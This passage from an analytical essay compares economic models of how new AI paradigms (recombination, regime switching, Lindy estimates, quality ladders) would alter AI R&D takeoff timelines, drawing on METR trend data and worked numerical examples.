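Their assumption is reasonable for a search that has to check every combination, since just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But researchers don't search this way. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the psychohistory essay quotes, observed that useless combinations never occurred to him. Jones's model depends on a similar kind of filtering, because researchers couldn't afford to test a trillion recipes one by one. If they had to, the number of draws could grow only as fast as their budget, and with a thin tail, progress would slow.

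In a takeoff, the AI systems doing the searching would also keep improving. θ would then depend on whether their judgement improved faster than the set of combinations became harder to search. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the difficulty of searching eventually grows faster, but that could happen long after a takeoff of a year or two.

### Near and distant combinations

A combination may be more radical if it joins ideas from fields that have little in common. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) examines whether AI encourages companies to attempt such combinations. It models knowledge as a network in which the distance between two ideas measures how dissimilar they are. Distant combinations succeed less often, but those that succeed bring larger gains and create more opportunities for later research. The paper's example is econophysics, which applies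 the methods of physics to financial markets and gave researchers in both fields something new to build on. The rest of the model is a quality ladder, so an innovator's profits are temporary.

AI does a share α of the research tasks and people do the rest. In the simulations, the success rate at distance d is proportional to

e^(−d / (1 + 2α))

As AI's share rises from zero to nearly 100%, the success rate increases 3.8-fold at a distance of 2 but only 1.4-fold at a distance of 0.5. AI therefore makes distant combinations relatively easier. But it also helps rivals, so each innovator's profits end sooner. This discourages distant combinations in particular, because the opportunities they create attract more rivals. A company increases the distance until the extra quality no longer makes up for the extra difficulty and the faster loss of its lead.

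The main result is that more automation can first encourage radical research and then discourage it. In the baseline simulation, companies attempt increasingly distant combinations until AI does about 80 percent of the tasks, and nearer ones after that. Knowledge still grows faster because innovations become more frequent. In another simulation, distant innovations create more opportunities and researchers get in each other's way less. The turning point comes at only about 25 percent automation, and growth starts to slow at about 70 percent. If near and distant innovations created equal opportunities, automation would always encourage more distant ones.

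Bazzichi and colleagues also find that companies choose nearer combinations than would be best for society if each innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than a factor of about 2.7. Innovators ignore what others gain from later discoveries, but they consider that those discoveries will end their own profits.

The model treats AI's share of research as given, so it has no feedback loop. A takeoff modeller could let the share rise with S, and research might then become more radical early in a takeoff and more incremental later. This would depend heavily on competition, because a company that was far ahead and kept its methods secret would have less reason to fear replacement and might keep attempting distant combinations.

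The assumption that AI helps most with distant combinations is open to question. Models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, predict the opposite order, in which weak AI encourages incremental research by making work in familiar areas easier, and only very capable AI encourages researchers to move further from those areas. The evidence they review is also mixed. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, but that the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. But Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led to more basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

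### A radical result in computer science

In October 2026, AI systems produced a discovery that goes well beyond refinement. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, when each condition involves at most three of the variables. Checking every choice takes up to 2^n steps. Researchers had found algorithms that need roughly 1.31^n, and ordinary progress meant lowering the 1.31 slightly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst case always takes exponential time, so nobody could ever bring that number arbitrarily close to 1 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

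Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm without human input. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many choices satisfy the conditions. OpenAI had released a refutation by its own AI a day earlier, so the discovery probably wasn't just one system's luck.

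The example has limits as evidence about new AI paradigms. The hypothesis was a well-known, precisely stated target, whereas nobody can state in advance what the next AI paradigm should look like. The new algorithm may also be slow in practice. For instance, an exponent of n/log₂ n would refute the hypothesis, but with a million variables it would still be about 50,000. And a computer could check the proof, because it exists in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, so checking it didn't require people to understand the whole argument. According to the website that hosts the paper, people understand only "some parts" of it.

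### Ideas or tests?

Most AI research has no such check, so the scarce resource may be tests of ideas rather than ideas. Even in mathematics, generating ideas is sometimes the easy part. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. This led to a new lower bound, a partial result short of a proof.

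A numerical check can take seconds, while a test of a new way to train large models can take months. Suppose that one candidate idea in 1,000 would lead to a new paradigm and that a laboratory can run 20 full-scale tests a year. If it chooses candidates at random, it will wait 50 years on average for a success. If AI researchers suggest a hundred times as many candidates of the same quality, the wait won't get any shorter.

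Small preliminary experiments would help much more. Suppose they pass 90 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad ones. About one in 56 of the ideas that pass will be good, so the average wait falls to 2.8 years. The laboratory now needs about 390 candidates a year to fill its 20 full-scale tests, so more ideas are useful up to that number. If AI researchers with better judgement passed only 2.5 percent of the bad ideas, the wait would fall to 1.4 years and the laboratory could use about 770 candidates a year.

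These figures assume that the best ideas look promising in small experiments, but an architecture whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does, might not look promising at small scale. If only 20 percent of the good ideas passed the small experiments, and 5 percent of the bad ones still did, the average wait would be 12.5 years.

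## Regime switching and changes in the growth rate

Recombinant models are meant to explain where a new paradigm comes from, whereas a regime-switching model describes only its effect, a change in how fast something grows. Unlike the gain from a jump in level, the gain from faster growth accumulates gradually. If growth rises from 1.6 to 2.4 doublings a year, it takes almost four years to gain three extra doublings, but the gain keeps increasing after that.

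### Hamilton's hidden states

The standard version comes from the economist James Hamilton, who published *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* in 1989. The economy is always in one of two states, which nobody can observe directly, and each state has its own average growth rate, μ:

growth in quarter t = μ(state in quarter t) + random noise

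The economy moves between the states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state (a Markov process). Hamilton fitted the model to US output from 1951 to 1984. Output grew by an average of 1.2 percent a quarter in one state and shrank by 0.4 percent in the other. Growth had about a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next quarter, so it lasted about ten quarters on average. Contraction had about a 75 percent chance of continuing and lasted about four quarters on average.

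Hamilton inferred the state by updating the probability of a contraction every quarter. If there was a 10 percent chance that the economy was contracting last quarter, the chance for this quarter, before any new data arrive, is 0.10 × 0.755 + 0.90 × 0.095, or 16 percent. Statisticians then report that output fell by 0.4 percent. Given the usual noise, this is nearly eight times as likely in a contraction as in an expansion, so the probability rises to 60 percent. Another quarter like it would raise the probability to 88 percent. This example leaves out the correlation between neighbouring quarters, which Hamilton also modelled. The contractions he inferred closely matched the official dates of recessions.

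The method suits recessions because they recur. The US had seven in those years, so the data included several contractions to learn from. AI researchers, by contrast, are unlikely to go back to the methods they used before deep learning. Each new paradigm is therefore a new state, and nobody can estimate its growth rate until it has started.

Even then, detecting a switch takes time. Suppose S normally doubles once a quarter, there is a 2.5 percent chance each quarter of a permanent switch to two doublings a quarter, and measurements are typically off by one doubling. If the pace switches and every measurement shows exactly two doublings, Hamilton's method takes six quarters to put the probability of a switch above 50 percent and ten to put it above 90 percent. A takeoff lasting nine months, or three quarters, would be over before the method detected it.

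### A switch with a cause

Hamilton does not explain why the states in his model change. In Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), the economy itself causes the change. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers Galor and Weil's model perhaps the most comprehensive model of the great economic transitions.

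More people produce more inventions, so technology improves faster as the population grows. For most of history, the extra output fed more people, and income per person stayed roughly the same. But once technology changes fast enough, parents gain by educating their children, and this education speeds up technological change further. Families eventually choose to have fewer children and educate them more, and income per person starts to rise.

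Suppose that technology improves by 0.1 percent a year for every 100 million people, that parents begin to pay for schooling when progress reaches 0.5 percent a year, and that schooling doubles progress. As the population grows from 100 million to 500 million, progress rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, then jumps to 1 percent. Someone who knew the threshold and tracked the population could have forecast this switch, but estimating a constant yearly probability from earlier centuries would have led them to conclude that switches almost never happen.

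Takeoff models already contain one switch of this kind, because the software feedback loop starts when AI can do the research. A new paradigm might also have a threshold, such as a minimum size of training run. The growth of computing power would then predict its arrival better than the dates of past paradigms would.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, applied the idea of regimes to the whole of human history. He used 54 estimates of world output, going back to two million B.C. and based mostly on population, and described them as a series of "modes", each with a constant doubling time. He combined neighbouring modes x and y with the formula

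(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is simply the sum of the two. If a is very large, total output follows whichever mode is larger and the switch is abrupt, while a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which complemented farming. The version he revised in May 2000 contains these estimates:

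| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140-fold | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson assumed that the next mode's speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. (Another version of the paper, which Hanson describes as only weak evidence, gives days instead of weeks.) The start date is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, like the growth of brains, the next mode would begin in 2072.

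Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* notes that only a handful of things have caused growth to speed up so far, and this small sample is the main objection to its projection. Only two of the speed-ups, 250-fold and 140-fold, occurred in the human economy. If the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a bell curve, the 95 percent prediction interval for the next growth rate based on these two runs from slower than today's to a doubling about once an hour. Including the speed-up from brains to hunting narrows the interval to doubling times between three days and eight weeks, but Hanson acknowledges that brain size isn't directly comparable to world output.

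The projection also depends on the formula for combining modes. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years.

Hanson tested both versions by using data up to 1900 to predict growth by 2000. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late, although it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right. Industry was well under way by 1900, so this tests the extrapolation of a mode that has already started, not whether anybody could have foreseen industry from the record of hunting and farming.

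Testing the forecast itself could take a very long time. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, restates that Hanson expects a new growth mode within about a century, with the economy then doubling every month or faster. One reader of the blog complained that this is hardly a prediction, because almost everyone who heard it will be dead before it can be proved wrong.

Hanson's picture suggests looking for a new AI paradigm while it is still small, because a faster growth mode can exist long before it affects the total. He notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Suppose a new kind of AI research contributes a thousandth as much to S as existing methods, but its contribution doubles four times a year while theirs doubles once. After two years, S grows only about 18 percent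 faster than it did at the start. After three years and four months, the new research contributes as much as everything else, and S grows 2.5 times as fast as at the start. Somebody who tracked each kind of research separately would have had years of warning.

### One accelerating process

Roodman interprets a similar historical record without any regimes. In his model, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

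growth rate of y = s y^B

Here y is gross world product, and random shocks push it above or below its expected path. The equation has the same form as the closed-loop equation for software, with B in place of λ − β. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. On a suitable graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gradual fluctuations around a straight line.

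The fitted model makes infinite output practically certain, with a median date of 2047, but Roodman doesn't expect this to happen. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output could yet collapse or, most plausibly because of AI, grow enormously. Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

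Hanson also tried a single accelerating curve and found an average error of 10 percent, far worse than with his modes. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and the curve has three, so his model was bound to fit more closely. According to Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, which is slower than both interpretations imply. Hanson's preferred parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold over that period. Without the random shocks, Roodman's equation and his 2047 date imply growth of roughly 6.5 percent a year in 2019.

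Philippon (2023) proposes a third interpretation in *Additive Growth*. He finds that productivity rises each year by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Whether a change in growth counts as a change of regime therefore depends on the trend the modeller expects, as does the size of a jump.

Economic theory offers some support for acceleration. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes it, and that acceleration follows easily if output funds research and research raises output. But no equally simple theory explains why income per person in the United States grew at a steady 1.7 percent a year from 1820 while population growth fell to a quarter of its former rate.

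### A yearly chance of a new slope

Kokotajlo raised the possibility of regime switching in AI in a December 2025 post by AI Futures, when he asked whether to treat new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the trend's slope. The simplest version has a constant hazard rate h, so the chance of a switch within t years is

1 − e^(−ht)

With h at 10 percent a year, it is 39 percent within five years.

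Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone after 16 more doublings of S, and S doubles 1.6 times a year. Without a switch, the milestone is ten years away. A switch that doubled the slope after five years would bring it forward by two and a half years. With a switching hazard of 10 percent a year and at most one switch, the median date is eight and a half years away, and there is a 37 percent chance that no switch comes before the milestone. If the switch were equally likely to double the slope or to halve it, perhaps in the second case because a source of easy gains had run out, the median would return to ten years, but the possible dates would range from five years to twenty.

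In a takeoff model, a switch could change the returns r. It could also double the constant δ, which would halve the time each later doubling of S takes without changing whether successive doublings get shorter or longer.

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. A short record with one or two changes in slope wouldn't give a much better estimate, for the same reason that a single jump is little evidence of how often jumps occur.

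### The Lindy estimate

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, avoids estimating a hazard rate. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted T years so far will probably last about as long again. If today is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms, the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years if that share is below T/(T + t), so the chance that the next paradigm arrives within t years is

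P = t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years, 50 percent within nine and 75 percent within 27. The implied hazard rate is about 11 percent a year at first and falls as the wait gets longer.

Alexander argues that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm can't conclude from this that it is far away. The sceptics he has in mind include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks large language models were a wrong turn, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with something else.

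The result depends heavily on which past advances count as comparable. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. If that makes them comparable, the gap that began with the transformer in 2017 ended with reasoning models in 2024, and a new one started.

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
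|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 percent |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25 percent |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43 percent |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60 percent |

LeCun would presumably reject the bottom two rows, because both advances improved large language models without replacing them.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. In 2018, a year after the transformer was introduced, the formula would have given a 50 percent chance of a successor within a year and an 89 percent chance by 2026. If no advance since then counts as a successor, an outcome with an 11 percent probability has occurred. That doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how soon the rule predicts that anything new will be replaced.

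Alexander considers the objection that the easiest paradigms have already been found. He replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which roughly cancels this effect, and that AI research has grown unusually fast, so the next paradigm should come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. The formula can also be applied to research effort instead of years. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the next three years will contain slightly more research than the past nine, and the formula gives 53 percent instead of 25.

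*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also makes an argument that would render the arrival date of a new paradigm almost irrelevant. Laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger training runs keep producing gains. If the gains stop, laboratories will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume at its old pace after a few months. In this account, crossing a threshold triggers the switch, as in Galor and Weil's model, but the slope of progress never changes, so a smooth curve would be adequate. Reasoning models contradict both parts of this account because they arrived before pretraining had stalled and then raised the slope.

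### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson developed a more general version of the same approach in 2021 to estimate when AGI might arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains it step by step. Each year is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a guess for the first year, p₁, and lowers the estimate after every failure. The more "virtual successes" the forecaster assumes, the more slowly the estimate falls. If the first guess was 1 in 100 and 100 years pass without success, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

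With one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice, the chance of success within the next t years after T years of failure works out as

P = t / (T + t + 1/p₁ − 1)

This is Lindy's formula with an extra term in the denominator, which disappears if p₁ is 1. Alexander's estimate therefore matches that of a forecaster who was certain in 2017 that a successor to the transformer would appear within a year. A forecaster who gave that a 10 percent chance would now put the probability of a new paradigm within three years at 14 percent. When trials are calendar years, Davidson's method with one virtual success makes Lindy's law a lower limit on the wait, whereas Alexander treats it as an upper limit.

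In separate versions, Davidson also counted each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power of the largest training run, as a trial. With trials starting in 1956, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent with calendar years (which implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 300), 8 percent with research and 15 percent with computing power. He combined these estimates, made some further adjustments and arrived at 8 percent.

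Davidson deliberately calculated these figures without considering how capable AI has become. He lists this as a weakness, and by now it makes the figures a poor forecast of AGI. The omission matters less for paradigms, because nobody has a good measure of how close researchers are to the next one. But Davidson relied on a collection of comparable technologies and mathematical conjectures to choose p₁, and anyone modelling AI paradigms would have to find an equivalent collection.

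### Has the trend in AI already broken?

By several measures, AI progress has become faster since 2024. The cause could be a new paradigm, a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, or help from AI systems. A new paradigm could sustain the faster pace for years. Expanding reinforcement learning would stop speeding up progress once its share of computing power could no longer grow. Help from AI should increase as AI improves, so the pace would keep rising.

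The nonprofit METR (2026) tracks the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task they complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These rates equal growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because horizon estimates fell for two versions of GPT-4 and rose for newer models. The confidence intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much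 better than an accelerating, hyperbolic curve. It also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The timing suggests that the faster pace came from reinforcement learning, which companies began to scale up in 2024. Help from AI is unlikely to explain a change that early, since the evidence for any productivity gain was still inconclusive in February 2025. If Kokotajlo is right that this boost is temporary, it could end quite soon. If reinforcement learning used 5 percent of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would reach half of the total after two and a half years, and soon afterwards could grow only as fast as the total. Kokotajlo thought it plausible but unlikely that the faster pace was the start of an accelerating curve.

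METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This unevenness is consistent with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. It also gives reason to doubt that a single growth rate describes all the capabilities AI research needs.

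Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up at about the same time, in April 2024, probably for the same reason. The index can't be used to tell whether a new paradigm or a one-time expansion caused the change, because reasoning models involved both. OpenAI introduced a new way to use reinforcement learning, and companies then rapidly increased the computing power they used for it. The two explanations can be distinguished only once that computing power can no longer grow faster than the rest. If progress stays fast after that, the new method itself probably raised the rate of progress.

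The most recent evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) they estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

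METR's comparison period begins just before Epoch AI's break, so it already reflects the faster pace of the reasoning era. If the two indexes were comparable, two increases of 1.9 times would make Anthropic's current pace about 3.6 times the pace before 2024. The slowdown Kokotajlo expected has not appeared in these figures.

It is also unclear whether the slope has changed at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that progress across Anthropic's released models could be a single jump with Claude Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. For several months, outsiders who see only released models might therefore mistake a new slope for a jump.

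METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, although other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. If the 80 percent is right, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If computing power normally contributes half of all progress and has kept growing at its usual rate, AI would then have to be making software improve 2.4 times as fast.

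The evidence for what caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that it happened. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. A new training method that Anthropic hasn't published could explain part of the acceleration. AI systems might have helped to find such a method, so the possible causes can overlap.

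If AI is the main cause, the hazard rate for new paradigms probably isn't constant either. Suppose new paradigms arrived at a rate of 10 percent a year before the acceleration, and this rate rises in proportion to the pace of research. Doubling the pace of research would then raise the chance of another new paradigm within five years from 39 to 63 percent.

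## The models compared on one baseline

The economic models differ on when a new paradigm arrives and what it changes. How much these differences matter depends on how each kind of change affects the same takeoff. In the baseline with r = 1.2 and p = 0.5, the first doubling of S takes one month, and each later one takes 5.6 percent less time than the one before. The first six doublings take 5.2 months and the next six take 3.7, so S grows 4,096-fold in 8.9 months.

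### One shift after the sixth doubling

| Shift after the sixth doubling | Arithmetic for twelve doublings (months) | Twelve doublings | Twenty-four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 + 3.7 | 8.9 months | 13.4 months |
| Sixteenfold jump in S | 5.2 + 1.1 | 6.3 months | 10.8 months |
| The same jump after three months without progress | 5.2 + 3 + 1.1 | 9.3 months | 13.8 months |
| Returns rise to r = 2 | 5.2 + 2.9 | 8.1 months | 9.5 months |
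| Returns fall to r = 0.7 | 5.2 + 6.4 | 11.6 months | 65 months |

A sixteenfold jump equals four doublings. It skips the seventh through tenth doublings, which would have taken 2.6 months, and leaves the eleventh and twelfth, which take 0.56 and 0.53 months. This timing assumes that the jump makes further progress harder. If the new approach instead makes new easy improvements available, the workforce, now sixteen times larger, quadruples the pace. The last two doublings then take about ten days, and the total falls to 5.6 months.

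The three-month build-up cancels the jump because progress was already fast. The old approach would have produced 4.7 doublings in those three months, slightly more than the four from the jump. Timing also matters, because the same jump would save 3.7 months at the start of the takeoff but only 1.8 months after the twelfth doubling, while a fixed-length build-up always takes three.

If the build-up consisted of research labour, it would get shorter as the workforce grew. After six doublings there are 64 times as many AI researchers, and at p = 0.5 they together work eight times as fast as the original group. They would finish three months of the original group's work in 11 days, and the twelve doublings would take 6.7 months.

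A company could also keep half its researchers on the old approach during the build-up, so that S kept growing. Even if this didn't lengthen the build-up, it would help only if improvements to the old approach carried over to the new one. Otherwise the twelve doublings would still take 9.3 months.

The seventh doubling takes 0.71 months whether returns (r) rise, fall or stay the same, but the gap widens with each later doubling. The twelfth takes nine days if r rises to 2, 16 days if it stays at 1.2 and 45 days if it falls to 0.7. Over 24 doublings, a 17-million-fold gain, the sixteenfold jump still saves only 2.6 months, while the rise in returns saves almost four months and the fall adds more than four years.

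Raising the ceiling also matters more over a longer span. Suppose that r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero over 36 doublings, or about 11 orders of magnitude, as in Davidson and Houlden's rule. The first 12 doublings then take 10.4 months, and all 24 take 50 months. If a new paradigm doubles the total distance to the ceiling after the sixth doubling, and r stays proportional to the share of the distance remaining, the first 12 take 9.9 months, about two weeks less, and all 24 take 20 months, two and a half years less.

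### A takeoff model with random steps

At least one takeoff model from 2026 already replaces smooth progress with discrete steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the smooth feedback equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In that equation, r is about 1.39, the first doubling takes roughly 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. Li and colleagues keep the feedback but let improvements arrive at random, at a rate that rises with current capability.

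They calculate when the model reaches infinite capability. Neither paper expects this to happen, but the date is a convenient measure of how fast the takeoff is. The smooth equation gives 16.7 months. The random version gives a range of dates, which depends on the size of each improvement:

| Size of each improvement | Average date | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
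| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost 0 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

Larger steps delay the average date but also make a very early date more likely. The chance of an early date depends on what the modeller holds fixed, and Li and colleagues keep the initial average growth rate of ln S the same in every row. The threshold for an explosion stays at r = 1 when timing is random.

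Even for an observer who knows all the parameters, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining. With twofold steps, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37 percent of its average, whether that average is nineteen months or one month.

Large steps also make an acceleration harder to notice in time. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and only has to decide between steady growth and one specific acceleration. To keep the chance of error at 5 percent or less, the observer needs to see 130 improvements if each is 1 percent. That takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the explosion. With twofold improvements, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves 1.7 months. With tenfold improvements, only about eight days are left. Real observers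 know much less, so they would probably need longer.

In economic terms, Li and colleagues' model is a quality ladder inside a feedback loop. Every step raises S, but r never changes and no paradigm reaches a ceiling. They acknowledge that the size of a step is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in data. Their result is therefore a good guide to the effect of random timing, but it leaves out the changes in returns and ceilings that matter most over long spans.

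### What each model specifies

The next table compares the models by the six questions from the start. It describes their basic versions, which later authors have often extended.

| Model | Trigger | Size | What changes afterwards | Initial cost | Does more research bring it sooner? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Arrives from outside; people switch once it has enough components | Depends on its basic quality and its components | Level of S, then growth as components accumulate | Yes, while researchers build components | Shortens the build-up but not the wait for the technology | How much of today's software and hardware carries over |
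| Quality ladder | Random success in research | One fixed step | Level of S only | None | Yes | Dates of past advances and research effort |
| Jump distribution | Random | Drawn from a distribution | Level of S, and the later pace if the modeller allows it | None | Only if the modeller links frequency to research | Sizes of many past advances |
| Exhaustion | The old paradigm runs short of improvements | Size of the new stock of improvements | The paradigm's ceiling and the pace of refinement | Yes, the search for a successor | Yes, by using up the old stock faster and often by speeding up the search | Remaining improvements and length of search |
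| Recombination | A new combination or ingredient | Depends on the upper tail of idea quality | Level of S and the supply of further ideas | Cost of testing | Yes, until tests are the scarce resource | Number and quality of ideas tested |
| Regime switching | A random event or a threshold | Change in the growth rate | Pace of progress or returns | None | Only if research affects the trigger | A long record with several switches |

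No single row covers all six questions well, but a modeller can combine rows. Exhaustion is a natural choice for the timing of a new paradigm, and a jump distribution for the size of its initial gain. Suppose the old paradigm runs out after the sixth doubling and developing a successor takes three months. The baseline's twelve doublings then take 11.2 months if the successor immediately brings one doubling, 9.3 months if it brings four, and 8.2 months if it brings six or more. A modeller could also add a build-up from the theory of general-purpose technologies and draw a new r for each paradigm, as in regime switching.

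Bazzichi and colleagues already combine recombination with a quality ladder, but some combinations count the same effect twice. The exponent β in the Jones equation makes ideas harder to find as S rises, and an exhaustion model makes them harder to find as a paradigm's stock shrinks. Adding a shrinking stock without lowering β therefore counts this slowdown twice. Similarly, a model with both a fixed-step quality ladder and a separate jump distribution might count the transformer twice.

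Researchers' attention may also connect exhaustion and recombination. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. AI's share of papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025, and more than half of all moves between subfields ended in AI. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough draws in researchers whose other ideas might have contributed to the next one. In a takeoff model, refining one paradigm would then leave fewer ingredients for the next. Thousands of copies of one AI system might make this worse, because they would have similar judgement about what to try.

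The evidence for this is indirect. Lu and colleagues count each distinct noun in the papers' abstracts as an idea, so a field that settled on a common vocabulary would seem to have fewer ideas. They found that the number of active ideas fell somewhat below its expected level at the end of the AlexNet period and far below it at the end of the transformer period. They consider the data since 2022 too limited for a definite conclusion.

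### The case for a smooth multiplier

Modellers have good reasons to keep a single smooth multiplier. Most advances are partial, and many small ones average out. If the baseline's progress came in randomly timed steps of 10 percent, the time for twelve doublings would have a standard deviation of about one month. With twofold steps it would be 2.7 months, which is still small compared with the uncertainty about r.

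The one-time gains in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model may also average out. The forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, very loosely estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional work before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software. If developers release a new model every month or two, gains of that size look like a steady trend.

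The fitted trend also includes past paradigm shifts. If a third of the doublings behind the estimate of r = 1.2 came from new paradigms, r for refinement alone is only 0.8. Suppose the baseline runs at r = 0.8, and a new paradigm adds a sixteenfold jump after the sixth doubling and brings its own easy improvements. The new paradigm again contributes a third of the doublings, and all twelve take 8.4 months, close to the smooth model's 8.9. Adding the same jump but leaving r at 1.2 gives 5.6 months, because it counts new paradigms twice.

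A new paradigm may keep progress on the same smooth trend. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that past paradigms were useful because they let developers keep scaling when an older approach no longer turned extra computing power into results efficiently. Developers could also combine early versions of a new approach with existing models, which would spread out its gains over time.

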